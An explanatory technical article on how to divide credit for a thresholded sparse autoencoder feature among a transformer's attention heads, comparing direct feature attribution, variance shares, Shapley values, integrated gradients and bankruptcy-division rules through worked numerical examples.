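# Dividing credit for a thresholded sparse autoencoder feature among attention heads: Sobol indices, linear attribution and Shapley methods

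## How attention heads add up to a thresholded feature

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how to restate what a trained neural network computes as steps a person can follow. Most of this work concerns transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. For each token of a text (a word or a piece of a word), a transformer holds a long vector of numbers. Researchers search these vectors for features, which are directions that correspond to something recognisable, such as "this sentence is a question". They often do this with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). They may then ask which parts of the model produced a feature on a given text. In an attention layer, the candidates are the attention heads, whose effects on the feature add up. But the SAE then passes the sum through a threshold, after which it is no longer obvious how much of the result to credit to each head.

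### Heads and the residual stream

A transformer builds up its vector for a token by repeated addition. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how the token starts as an embedding, a vector that the model looks up for it, and each layer then computes another vector and adds it. The running total is called the residual stream. Attention layers, which bring in information from earlier tokens, alternate with MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which transform each token's vector separately. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. GPT-2 Small, an old and much-studied language model, has 12 heads in each of its 12 layers, or 144 in total.

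A head multiplies the vector at the current position and each earlier one by a fixed matrix, which yields one "value" vector per position. It then takes a weighted average of these, with weights that depend on how well each position matches the current one. This average is the head's output, z_j for head j, and is often 64 or 128 numbers long. The model joins the outputs of all heads in the layer end to end, multiplies the joined vector by a matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that splitting this matrix into one block per head, multiplying each z_j by its own block and summing the products gives the same result. An SAE can be split by head in the same way.

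### From head outputs to a feature activation

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network trained on a model's internal vectors. The encoder turns a vector into a long list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the decoder rebuilds the vector as a sum of feature directions weighted by those activations. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs for Google's Gemma 3 models with dictionaries of roughly 16,000 to a million features. In the smallest dictionary, at the strictest sparsity setting, about 10 features are active on each token, so the average feature is active on about 0.06% of tokens.

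Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the method to attention. They trained one SAE on the concatenated outputs of all heads in a layer, rather than one per head, because several heads may build a feature together. One feature fires when "board" is a likely next token because it followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, as on the second "black" in a text that already contains "blackboard".

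Consider a single feature of such an SAE, in a layer with n heads. The encoder stores a weight vector for the feature, exactly as long as the joined head outputs, and this vector therefore falls into n slices w_1, …, w_n. The dot product of a slice with the matching head's output is a single number, the head contribution:

c_j = w_j · z_j

Adding up the contributions and a constant b, the encoder bias, gives the pre-activation:

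s = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_n + b

The feature activation is what remains after the threshold, in the simplest case

f = max(0, s)

Every step up to s is addition, so the split by head is exact on every token. Many SAEs subtract a fixed vector from the input before applying the weights, but this changes only the constant. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) fold this vector into the encoder's parameters after training in *Gemma Scope*, an earlier set of SAEs for Gemma 2.

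Suppose a layer has three heads, and on some token they contribute 3, 2 and 1 to a feature whose bias is −4. The contributions add up to 6, so the pre-activation and the activation are both 2.

### Three threshold rules

The function max(0, s) is called the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. It replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The first SAEs for language models used it. Two alternatives, JumpReLU and TopK, have since become common. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) describes both, along with newer variants of TopK.

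JumpReLU keeps the pre-activation s only where it exceeds a positive cutoff θ, which training sets separately for each feature: f = s if s > θ, and f = 0 otherwise. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed it for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead* to separate whether a feature fires from how large it is, a separation that also matters for credit. A feature's pre-activation is often slightly positive on tokens where the feature is absent. A ReLU SAE can suppress these false positives by lowering the bias, but this also reduces every genuine activation, so the SAE underestimates the feature's size. A separate cutoff can suppress the false positives without shrinking the genuine activations.

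In the running example, a JumpReLU feature with bias 0 and cutoff 4 would fire on the same tokens as the ReLU feature with bias −4, those where the contributions sum to more than 4. Its activation would be 6, the exact sum of the contributions 3, 2 and 1, instead of 2. But the JumpReLU activation is discontinuous at the cutoff. If the sum drops from 4.1 to 3.9, the JumpReLU activation falls from 4.1 to 0, while the ReLU activation falls only from 0.1 to 0.

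TopK keeps the k largest pre-activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adopted it because it directly fixes the number of active features. The cutoff varies from token to token and depends on the other features. If k is 2 and two other features have pre-activations of 5 and 3, the example feature's pre-activation of 2 becomes 0, although the heads still contribute 3, 2 and 1 to it. A head can therefore switch a feature off by raising another feature above it, even if the head's contribution to the first feature stays the same.

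### Why the bias is usually negative

In a ReLU SAE, a feature fires when the contributions to it add up to more than −b, where b is its bias, so a more negative bias makes it fire on fewer tokens. Suppose the sum of the contributions is normally distributed over tokens, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. With b = 0, the feature fires on half of all tokens. With b = −4, the sum must be more than two standard deviations above its mean, which happens on 2.3% of tokens. A firing rate of 0.06% requires a bias of about −6.5.

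Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) base a training method on this relation in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*. Their algorithm measures how often each feature fires on recent data, lowers the bias of a feature that exceeds its target rate, and raises the bias of one that has almost stopped firing. It first scales the input vectors to length 1, then starts each bias at 0 and keeps it between −1 and 0.

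A negative bias also filters out noise. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) studies small networks that store more features than they have dimensions. The features' directions overlap slightly, so when one feature is present, it also produces weak signals for others. A negative bias pushes these weak signals below zero, and the ReLU then removes them.

A rare feature does not need a negative bias. If the contributions to a feature average well below zero, it can be just as rare with a bias of zero, because its rarity depends on the distance between the typical sum and the threshold. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues has no separate encoder bias, only a fixed vector that it subtracts from the input.

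### Attention-layer and residual-stream autoencoders

Whether the heads account for all of s depends on where the SAE sits. The SAEs of Kissane and colleagues and the attention SAEs in both Gemma Scope releases take only one layer's concatenated head outputs as input, so the heads and the bias make up the whole pre-activation.

Many other SAEs take the residual stream as input, including the one with 16 million features that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. The pre-activation is still a sum, but it also includes terms for the token's embedding, each preceding MLP and every head in every earlier layer. One layer's heads may contribute little to this sum. Lieberum and colleagues remark that a single attention or MLP layer typically adds only a small fraction of the residual stream. If we divide credit among that layer's heads, the other terms together act as a bias that changes from token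 to token.

Rescaling complicates the sum further. Gemma 2 normalises the combined output of an attention layer before adding it to the residual stream, and Gao and colleagues scale each input vector to unit length before encoding it. In both cases the divisor depends on all the terms, so changing one head's output alters what the other heads contribute. SAEs on the joined head outputs of Gemma 2 avoid the first problem because their input is taken before the normalisation.

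*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* raises a more basic objection. Later layers transform the outputs of earlier ones non-linearly, so changing an early term in the running model can also change the later terms. Heads in the same layer do not depend on each other in this way, but their outputs can still vary together because they share an input.

### Dividing an activation of 2

Connor Kissane and Robert Krzyzanowski first presented the split by head in a post on the forum LessWrong, where they described the feature activation itself as a sum over heads. Ali Shehper objected in a comment that the activation is the output of a ReLU, which is non-linear, so it is not clear that one can find each head's contribution to it. Shehper also suggested that this might explain an anomaly in the post, a head that looked important by its contributions but not by its decoder weights. Kissane and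 Krzyzanowski replied that they always use the pre-activation, which is linear in the head outputs and equals the activation whenever the feature is on, and they edited the post to say so.

The reply is right that the pre-activation s and the activation f are both 2 on the example token. But s includes the bias, and the head contributions that direct feature attribution reports add up to 6. The two values also differ wherever the feature is off, which for a sparse feature is on nearly every token. For example, contributions of 1, 1 and 1 give a pre-activation of −1 and an activation of 0. Even on a token where the two values agree, they respond differently to a change. If the first head's contribution is changed from 3 to 0, the pre-activation drops by 3, to −1, while the activation drops by only 2, to 0.

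None of the three heads could have switched the feature on alone, since the largest contributes 3 and the feature needs more than 4. The −4 belongs to no single head, but any shares that add up to 2 have to spread it over the heads somehow. Dividing the 2 in proportion to the contributions gives shares of 1, 2/3 and 1/3, but the arithmetic so far gives no reason to prefer these to other shares with the same total.

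That question is about one token, where the activation is a known number and the shares should account for it. Over a dataset, a researcher may instead want to know why the activation is high on some tokens and low on others, which means dividing its variance, the average squared distance from its mean. The two approaches can give the most credit to different heads. In one example, the bias is still −4, the first head contributes 3 and the third head 1 on every token, and the second head contributes 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the other half. The activation is then 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the rest, so its variance is 1. The second head accounts for all of that variance because only its contribution changes, but the first head makes the largest contribution whenever the feature is on.

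Work on attribution in general makes the same distinction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of methods that explain single predictions, treats SAGE as a boundary case because SAGE measures how much each input matters to a model's performance over a whole dataset. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) connects the two levels by describing SAGE values as single-example scores, computed on the model's loss, averaged over the dataset. But averaging token-level credit does not in general give a head's share of the variance. In the dataset just described, the first head has the largest average contribution of the three, but its share of the variance is zero.

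Biologists face this problem in disputes over genes and environment. *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance* (2006) starts from the widely accepted view that the effects of the two are so entangled in a single organism that neither deserves particular credit for a trait, though one of them may be responsible for more of the variation across a population. The standard tool for measuring responsibility for variation is analysis of variance, which is also the idea behind Sobol indices, the shares of a function's variance that trace back to each of its inputs. The paper argues that analysis of variance is badly suited to measuring causal efficacy. The first head in the example gives some support to this argument, since it explains none of the variance and the feature could never fire without it.

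## Linear attribution to heads and what the threshold does to it

The most common way to credit attention heads avoids the threshold by crediting each head with the amount it adds to the pre-activation s, the sum that enters the threshold. This is exact for s. For the feature activation f, it is right in some cases and wrong in others, and simple arithmetic shows which.

### From logits to features

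A transformer's last step turns the residual stream into logits, one score for each token in the vocabulary, and a higher logit makes the model more likely to predict that token next. Apart from rescaling the vector, this step multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one column per token. As *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) explains, a feature that writes its direction into the residual stream raises the logits of the tokens whose columns align with that direction. The vector a head adds to the residual stream has the same effect, so direct logit attribution credits the head with the dot product of that vector and the token's column.

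Kissane and colleagues used this method to compare two induction heads in GPT-2 Small. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. Head 5.1 (head 1 of layer 5, counting from zero) raised the correct token's logit much more once at least two tokens in a row matched the earlier passage, while the effect of head 5.5 stayed about the same.

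In the same paper they introduced direct feature attribution (DFA), which they named after direct logit attribution. It replaces the unembedding column with the feature's encoder weights, so the credit of head j is its head contribution:

DFA_j = c_j = w_j · z_j, and DFA_1 + … + DFA_n = s − b

The analogy is imperfect because a feature's sum must still pass the threshold, whereas a logit is the sum itself, up to the rescaling.

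DFA can also divide a head's credit among the earlier tokens it read from. A head's output is a weighted average of value vectors, so if we treat the attention weights as fixed, c_j is a weighted sum of the dot products of w_j with those vectors. For the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't", Kissane and colleagues split the pre-activation of a layer-10 feature at the last token. The word "is" received 0.52, "friend" 0.31 and "Dave" 0.11, while the marker that opens the text received −0.27. They then repeated the split on the vector at "is" and found a layer-2 feature there that is active on tokens following "Dave". The model had already copied information about Dave to "is", and the later layer read it from there. This recursive version also holds the normalisation factors fixed, and it stops at MLP layers, whose activation functions are non-linear.

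### A score from the decoder weights

Kissane and colleagues also proposed a score that needs no data. A feature's decoder direction d falls into one slice per head, just as its encoder weights do. The score of head j is the length of its slice divided by the sum of the lengths of all slices:

h_j = ‖d_j‖ / (‖d_1‖ + … + ‖d_n‖)

The score requires only the weights, so calculating it for every head and feature takes little compute. The researchers used it to list the ten features most associated with each of the 144 heads in GPT-2 Small. For 14 heads, all ten features were closely related. The researchers concluded that about 90% of the heads perform at least two tasks.

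This score is convenient, but it is the same on every token. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues point out in *Progress on Attention* that features of SAEs trained on attention outputs have no fixed assignment to heads, because the heads' contributions vary from prompt to prompt. The score also describes what the SAE writes out once a feature is active, without using the encoder weights that determine whether the feature becomes active. In GPT-2 Small, the decoder score and DFA ranked features similarly for most heads, with head 8.5 one of a few exceptions.

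### The "board" and "Which" features

Two features of GELU-2L, a small two-layer model, show how differently credit can be divided among heads. The first, the "board" feature from the previous section, is an induction feature. Over 10 million tokens, Kissane and colleagues credited head 1.6 with 94% of the "fraction of variance explained" for it. When they divided the credit by source token, most of it went to earlier occurrences of "board", and the share exceeded 99.9% when the feature's activation was above 5. Both results are consistent with an induction head that copies "board".

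The decoder score also works well for features of this kind. Of 586 features for which head 1.6 had a score of at least 0.6, 450 passed a test for induction behaviour. Of 500 features with a score below 0.1, only 3 passed.

The other feature is active in questions that begin with "Which". Three heads each received more than 10% of the credit, and all three mainly carried information from "Which" tokens. But in one text with two such tokens, head 1.7 attended most to the more recent one, while head 1.3 attended about equally to both.

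The anomaly Ali Shehper asked about also involves this feature, where DFA and the decoder score disagreed about head 5. The ReLU was suggested as a possible cause, which is unlikely because neither score includes it. A simpler explanation could be that the encoder and decoder have separate weights, so a head can have a long slice in one and a short slice in the other. The decoder score also ignores the size of the head's output, and the researchers' method of summarising DFA over many tokens credits a head for a contribution that never changes. Either of these could also explain the disagreement.

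Features that draw on several heads are common enough for the choice of method to matter. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained replacement attention layers made of thousands of small heads that each write in a single direction. About 25% of these corresponded to work spread over several original heads. Jermyn and colleagues trained a different replacement, the multi-token transcoder, which gives each feature its own fixed mixture of the original heads' attention patterns. When they restricted every feature to one head, the model usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same accuracy. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard, requiring a behaviour to be hard to interpret in any single head and to become clear only when several are viewed together.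 They knew of no confirmed example in a real language model.

### What "fraction of variance explained" measures

To get the 94%, the researchers squared each head's contributions, added the squares up over tokens, and divided by the total for all heads:

share of head j = (sum of c_j² over tokens) / (sum of c_k² over tokens and all heads k)

The formula never subtracts a mean, so despite its name it doesn't measure a share of variance. Suppose one head contributes 5 on every token, and another has a contribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Their mean squares are 25 and 1, so the first head gets 25/26 of the credit, or 96%, even though its contribution is constant and explains none of the variance.

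The dataset at the end of the previous section gives a similar result. The first head always contributed 3, the second contributed 2 on half of the tokens and 0 on the others, and the third always contributed 1. The average squares are 9, 2 and 1, so the heads get 75%, 17% and 8% of the credit, although the second causes all the variation. Squaring also removes the sign, so two heads that always contribute 5 and −5 each get half of the credit even though they cancel out.

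The effect of not subtracting the mean depends on which tokens are counted. Suppose a head contributes 8 on one token in a thousand and 0 on all others. Its average square is 0.064 and its variance is 0.0639, so subtracting the mean would change almost nothing. But if we count only the tokens on which it contributes 8, the average square is 64 and the variance is 0. The researchers describe the calculation in terms of the feature's activations, which suggests that they counted only tokens where the feature was on. In that case, the 94% for head 1.6 mainly reflects the size of its contributions. The variances of the other heads are still limited, because their squares make up 6% of the total and a variance is never larger than the corresponding average square. But the variance of head 1.6 could be anything from zero up to its average square.

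A share of variance in the proper sense follows from the fact that s is a sum. The variance of s is its covariance with itself, and the covariance of a sum is the sum of the covariances:

Var(s) = Cov(c_1, s) + … + Cov(c_n, s)

Dividing Cov(c_j, s) by Var(s) gives head j's covariance share. The shares add up to one, and the bias does not affect them because it is constant. Each share is also the slope of the best straight-line fit of c_j against s, so it measures how much the head's contribution tends to rise when s rises by 1. In the dataset above, the three shares are 0, 1 and 0.

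Covariance shares can be negative. If the second of two heads always contributes −3 times what the first does, then s is −2 times the first contribution, so the first head's share is −50% and the second's is 150%. This is a reasonable description of a head that partly cancels a stronger one, but the shares no longer divide a whole into parts. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, note that Cov(c_j, s) is the Shapley value of c_j in a game where each subset of contributions is worth the variance of its sum. They also note that it is negative when a variable is negatively correlated with another of much greater variance.

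The covariance share still divides the variance of s, and for a sparse feature most of that variation may be below the threshold. Suppose a feature has a bias of −4 and two heads whose contributions vary independently. Head A contributes 1 or −1 with equal probability. Head B contributes 8 on 1% of tokens and 0 on the rest. The variances are 1 and 0.63, so head A gets 61% of the credit. Yet the feature is on only when head B contributes 8, and head A then only determines whether the activation is 3 or 5. On the other 99% of tokens, the threshold removes head A's variation. Restricting the calculation to active tokens would exclude the variation below the threshold, but it changes the distribution and can make independent heads look correlated.

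### Linear attribution in current practice

Much of the work since 2025 on how features arise has used attribution graphs, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025). Each graph describes the model's computation on one prompt. The method replaces the model's MLP layers with transcoders, which are like SAEs but predict an MLP's output from its input, using sparse features. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the output logits and error terms for what the transcoders fail to predict. The value of an edge between two features is the earlier feature's activation times a weight.

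The method gets these weights by holding two non-linear parts of the model, the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, fixed at their values on the prompt. Each feature's pre-activation is then exactly the sum of its incoming edges. This is DFA with features, tokens and error terms in place of heads. Ameisen and colleagues compare the result to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and can diverge from it further away.

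Later work keeps this design. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how the open-source tool *circuit-tracer* detaches the fixed parts from the gradient calculation, so one backward pass yields all the edges into a node. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also freezes the ReLUs, which makes the whole model linear around a given input. *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026) still defines an edge as the direct linear effect of one node on another.

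Ordinary attribution graphs do not show which heads carried an edge. Information can pass through a chain of heads in successive layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, avoid this by training an SAE on the residual stream at every layer. Edges then connect only neighbouring layers and pass through at most one head. The part of an edge that head h carries, its head loading, is

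a_source × a_target × (v_target · O_h V_h v_source) × attention_h

Here a_source and a_target are the activations of the two features, and v_source and v_target are their decoder directions. O_h V_h v_source is head h's output for the source direction, and attention_h is how strongly the head attends from the target's position to the source's. The loading uses the target's decoder direction, whereas DFA uses its encoder weights. The loading also includes the target's activation as a factor, so it is zero whenever the target is off. Attributions through MLP layers are no longer linear, which is a drawback of the method.

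In one case, the heads were the most informative part of the graph. Kamath and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in separate prompts, whether a banana is yellow and whether it is red. In both graphs, information from "banana" led to the answer, but different heads carried it. When they changed the colour information that these heads used to decide where to attend, the answer to the first question switched from yes to no.

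Many heads can contribute to a single edge. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) compares GPT-2 with a version trained further to make its attention sparse. Covering 90% of the attribution took 3.4 times as many heads on average in the ordinary model as in the sparse one. In one example, more than forty heads contributed in the ordinary model, compared with five in the sparse version.

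### Removing one head

When the feature is on (f > 0), the ReLU is linear, so a small change in one head's contribution changes f by the same amount. This is the usual defence of linear attribution, but it fails once the change is large enough to switch the feature off.

Credit often serves to predict a large change: what would happen without the head. Suppose we set the contribution of head j to zero on a token where a ReLU feature is on. The pre-activation falls from f to f − c_j, and the activation becomes max(0, f − c_j). The drop is therefore

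f − max(0, f − c_j) = min(c_j, f)

DFA predicts a drop of c_j, which is right only if c_j does not exceed f. A head that suppresses the feature has a negative c_j, so it always meets this condition.

In the running example, three heads contribute 3, 2 and 1, the bias is −4 and the activation is 2. The table compares the predicted and actual drops for this feature and for the JumpReLU feature from the previous section, which has a bias of 0, a cutoff of 4 and an activation of 6.

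| Head removed | Drop predicted by DFA | Actual drop, ReLU | Actual drop, JumpReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With the ReLU, DFA overstates the effect of the first head, because it credits the head with 3 when removing it only lowers the activation from 2 to 0. With the JumpReLU, DFA understates the effects of the first two heads. For example, it credits the second head with 2, but removing that head lowers the sum to 4, which does not exceed the cutoff, so the activation drops from 6 to 0. The JumpReLU case matters for attribution graphs because the transcoders of Ameisen and colleagues use JumpReLU. With TopK, the effect of removing a head also depends on how the removal changes the other features.

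The ReLU prediction fails when c_j is larger than f. The other contributions and the bias then sum to less than zero, so the feature would be off without head j. DFA therefore overstates the effect of exactly those heads that are necessary for the feature to be active on that token. This happens even when the feature depends on only one head. If that head contributes 10, the other heads contribute nothing and the bias is −4, the activation is 6. Removing the head lowers the activation by 6, but DFA predicts a drop of 10.

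For a ReLU feature, a head with a larger contribution never causes a smaller drop in activation, although all heads with contributions of f or more cause the same drop. DFA is therefore more reliable for ranking heads on a single token than for predicting how much the activation will fall.

A baseline is the value that replaces an absent head's contribution, and zero is only one possible choice. If the first head contributes 2 on an average token, we could replace its 3 with 2. The activation would then fall from 2 to 1, as the linear calculation predicts. The further the baseline is below the actual contribution, the more likely the replacement is to make the feature cross the threshold.

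Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs with interventions of this larger kind. They removed features one at a time, compared the effect on later features with the influence computed from the graph, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. This supports using the graphs to judge which features matter most, but a rank correlation does not test whether the predicted effect sizes are right. Errors could also come from sources other than thresholds, because the interventions were made in the original model and the graph describes a replacement for it.

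### The bias and the inactive tokens

DFA does not assign the bias to any head. In the previous section, the running example's bias of −4 was spread in proportion to the heads' contributions, but it could also be divided equally. The shares would then be 5/3, 2/3 and −1/3, so the third head would appear to suppress a feature that it supports.

A JumpReLU feature without a bias has the same problem, even though its contributions add up to its activation, because the cutoff imposes the requirement instead. In the example, the heads' contributions must total more than 4 before any of them count, and the credits of 3, 2 and 1 do not reflect this.

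On tokens where the feature is off, there is no activation to divide. If three heads each contribute 1 and the bias is −4, DFA still gives each head a credit of 1, although removing any of them would leave the activation at 0. Methods that freeze the ReLU give every head a credit of 0. Neither result explains why the feature is off. That would require comparing the token with another on which a head contributed more.

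Attribution graphs usually leave out inactive features. The tool *circuit-tracer* computes effects only for features that are not zero, and Ameisen and colleagues list this omission among their method's limitations. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, they found that features for familiar names suppress "can't answer" features. To explain why the model answers a question, we need to know why the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They suggest that one could also search for inactive features that would turn on if a single other feature were removed.

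In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 where the text fitted the "board" feature's pattern but the feature was inactive. They checked all 68 by hand and found that an earlier passage often pointed more strongly to a different next token.

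## Shapley values and integrated gradients for a single token

In the running example, direct feature attribution (DFA) gives the heads credits of 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6 even though the feature activation is 2. The Shapley value and integrated gradients both divide the activation itself, so their credits add up to 2. To find a head's Shapley value, we switch whole heads on and off in every possible order. For integrated gradients, we turn all the heads up together from zero to full strength. The two methods give the same credits for a linear function, but usually different ones for a thresholded sum.

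### Heads as players in a game

The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how to divide what a group earns among its members. A game assigns a value to every subset of players, namely what that subset would earn without the others. For a feature, the players are the attention heads, and the value of a subset S is the activation that the feature would have if only the heads in S contributed:

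v(S) = max(0, (sum of c_j over the heads in S) + b)

The heads outside S count as contributing zero. In the running example, the contributions are 3, 2 and 1 and the bias is −4. The subset containing heads 1 and 2 has value 1, the full set has value 2, and every other subset has value 0.

If the heads join one at a time, each head can be credited with the increase in value when it joins. This credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all orders.

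| Order of joining | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2, 1, 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 3, 2, 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

For n heads, the Shapley value of head j is

φ_j = sum over all S without j of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with j) − v(S) ]

where |S| is the number of heads in S. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the heads in S join before head j.

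Owen and Prieur list four properties that a division of credit should have. The credits should add up to the value of the full group (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every subset that contains neither of them should get equal credit (symmetry). A player who never adds anything should get nothing (dummy). If we add two games together, each player's credit in the combined game should be the sum of its credits in the two games (additivity). Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only the formula above has all four properties.

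Additivity lets us attribute each feature separately and add up the results, because an SAE rebuilds its input as a weighted sum of feature activations. Symmetry explains why heads 1 and 2 both get 5/6 although they contribute 3 and 2. The Shapley value depends only on the values of the subsets, and exchanging one head for the other never changes those values.

We can also write a game as a sum of terms, one for each subset. A subset's term is its value minus the terms of all smaller subsets inside it. In the example, the single-head terms are all zero because no head reaches the threshold alone, so the whole activation comes from heads acting in combination. The term for heads 1 and 2 is 1, the terms for the other two pairs are 0, and the term for all three heads is 2 − 1 = 1. The Shapley value divides each term equally among the heads in it, so heads 1 and 2 get 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 each, and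 head 3 gets 1/3.

The number of subsets doubles with each additional player. *Model free variable importance for high dimensional data* (2022) notes that the Shapley values of d players depend on d × 2^(d−1) increments. For the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 Small, that is 24,576 increments between 4,096 subset values. Once we know the heads' contributions, each subset's value takes only a sum and a comparison, so the exact calculation takes little compute. For all 144 heads in the model, it is infeasible, and we would have to sample orderings of the heads at random.

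### Turning all heads up together

Integrated gradients starts from the same baseline of zero and multiplies all the contributions by a factor α, which rises from 0 to 1. At each point it takes the derivative of the activation with respect to a head's contribution, and it multiplies the average of these derivatives by the contribution:

IG_j = c_j × (average of ∂f/∂c_j as α goes from 0 to 1)

For a ReLU feature, the derivative is 0 while the feature is off and 1 while it is on. In the example, the scaled contributions sum to 6α, which exceeds 4 once α passes 2/3. The feature is therefore on for the last third of the path, and each head gets a third of its contribution: 1, 2/3 and 1/3.

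In general, let C be the sum of all contributions. With a negative bias, an active feature switches on at α = −b/C and stays on for the remaining share of the path, which is (C + b)/C, or f/C. Hence

IG_j = c_j × f / C

Integrated gradients from a zero baseline therefore gives the DFA credits, rescaled to add up to f. This is the proportional division of the 2 that appeared earlier without a justification.

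*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) states such a justification as an axiom called proportionality. If a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the credits should be proportional to the inputs. A thresholded sum of head contributions fits this description.

*Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* (2021) lists the axioms of both methods. Integrated gradients satisfies proportionality. The Shapley value of the game above instead satisfies demand monotonicity. If a function never decreases as an input rises, this axiom requires that raising the input not lower its credit. Both methods satisfy a symmetry axiom that is weaker than the one for games. It applies only when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, so it does not require equal credit for heads that contribute 3 and 2.

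The difference in monotonicity appears when a head suppresses the feature. Suppose the bias is −4, head A contributes 9 and head B contributes a negative amount.

| Contributions of A and B | Activation | Integrated gradients | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 and −3 | 2 | 3 and −1 | 3.5 and −1.5 |
| 9 and −4 | 1 | 1.8 and −0.8 | 3 and −2 |
| 9 and −5 | 0 | 0 and 0 | 2.5 and −2.5 |

As head B suppresses the feature more strongly, its Shapley value becomes more negative. Its integrated-gradients credit instead moves towards zero, because the rescaling factor f/C shrinks as the feature approaches the threshold. In the last row the feature is off, and integrated gradients gives both heads zero credit. The Shapley values show that head A would have switched the feature on and that head B prevented it. DFA also gives the two heads opposite signs on this token, but it would do so whether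 or not head B's suppression changed the activation. If all contributions are positive and the feature is still off, no subset can switch it on, so the Shapley values are also zero.

Integrated gradients also needs care with a JumpReLU, because of the jump at its cutoff. *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift* equates the method with Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, an older method from economics, only for continuous functions. In the JumpReLU version of the example, the bias is 0, the cutoff is 4 and the activation is 6. The derivative is again 0 for the first two thirds of the path and 1 for the last third, so averaging the derivatives gives credits of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. These add up to 2 instead of 6, because the average leaves out the jump from 0 to 4, which happens at a single point. If we replace the jump with a steep ramp, the missing 4 is also divided in proportion to the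 contributions, and the credits become 3, 2 and 1, the same as DFA. The Shapley values are 17/6, 17/6 and 1/3. They also add up to 6 but give the third head much less, since heads 1 and 2 produce an activation of 5 without it.

### Contributions as claims on an estate

Economists have studied the same division problem in another form: how to divide a bankrupt firm's estate among its creditors when it is too small to pay them all. In the survey *Axiomatic and game-theoretic analysis of bankruptcy and taxation problems*, Thomson (2014) traces the formal study of this problem to a 1982 paper by Barry O'Neill. O'Neill turned it into a cooperative game in which a group of creditors is worth whatever remains of the estate after all other creditors have been paid in full, or zero if nothing remains.

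For an active feature with non-negative contributions and a negative bias, this is exactly the game played by the heads. Let the activation f be the estate E and the contributions c_j the claims. The claims add up to C = f − b, so they exceed the estate by −b. For a group S,

E − (claims outside S) = (C + b) − (C − claims in S) = (claims in S) + b

If we replace negative results with zero, the left side gives O'Neill's value for S and the right side gives v(S). In the running example, three creditors claim 3, 2 and 1 from an estate of 2.

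The Shapley value then corresponds to what Thomson calls the random arrival rule. Creditors arrive in random order, each takes their full claim until the money runs out, and every creditor receives their average over all orders. The two agree because, when a head joins the game, the group's value rises by the smaller of two amounts: the head's claim, and what remains of the estate after the claims of the heads yet to join. A creditor who arrived just after those heads would receive the same amount. Each order of joining therefore gives the same division as the reverse order of arrival, so the averages over all orders are equal.

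Suppose we remove the heads one at a time in random order and credit each head with the resulting drop in activation. A head's Shapley value is its average credit over all orders. The first head removed gets min(c_j, f), the same drop as in the single-head removals of the previous section.

Integrated gradients corresponds to the proportional rule, which gives every creditor the same fraction of their claim. Thomson describes several other rules, and three of them give different answers again.

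| Rule | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional (integrated gradients) | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Random arrival (Shapley value) | 5/6 | 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Talmud | 3/4 | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Constrained equal awards | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Constrained equal losses | 3/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

Constrained equal awards gives each claimant the same amount, and constrained equal losses subtracts the same amount from each claim, in both cases capped at the claimant's claim. Dividing the bias of −4 equally among the heads, as in the previous section, gave the third head −1/3. Constrained equal losses instead sets that head's credit to zero and takes the rest of the loss from the other two.

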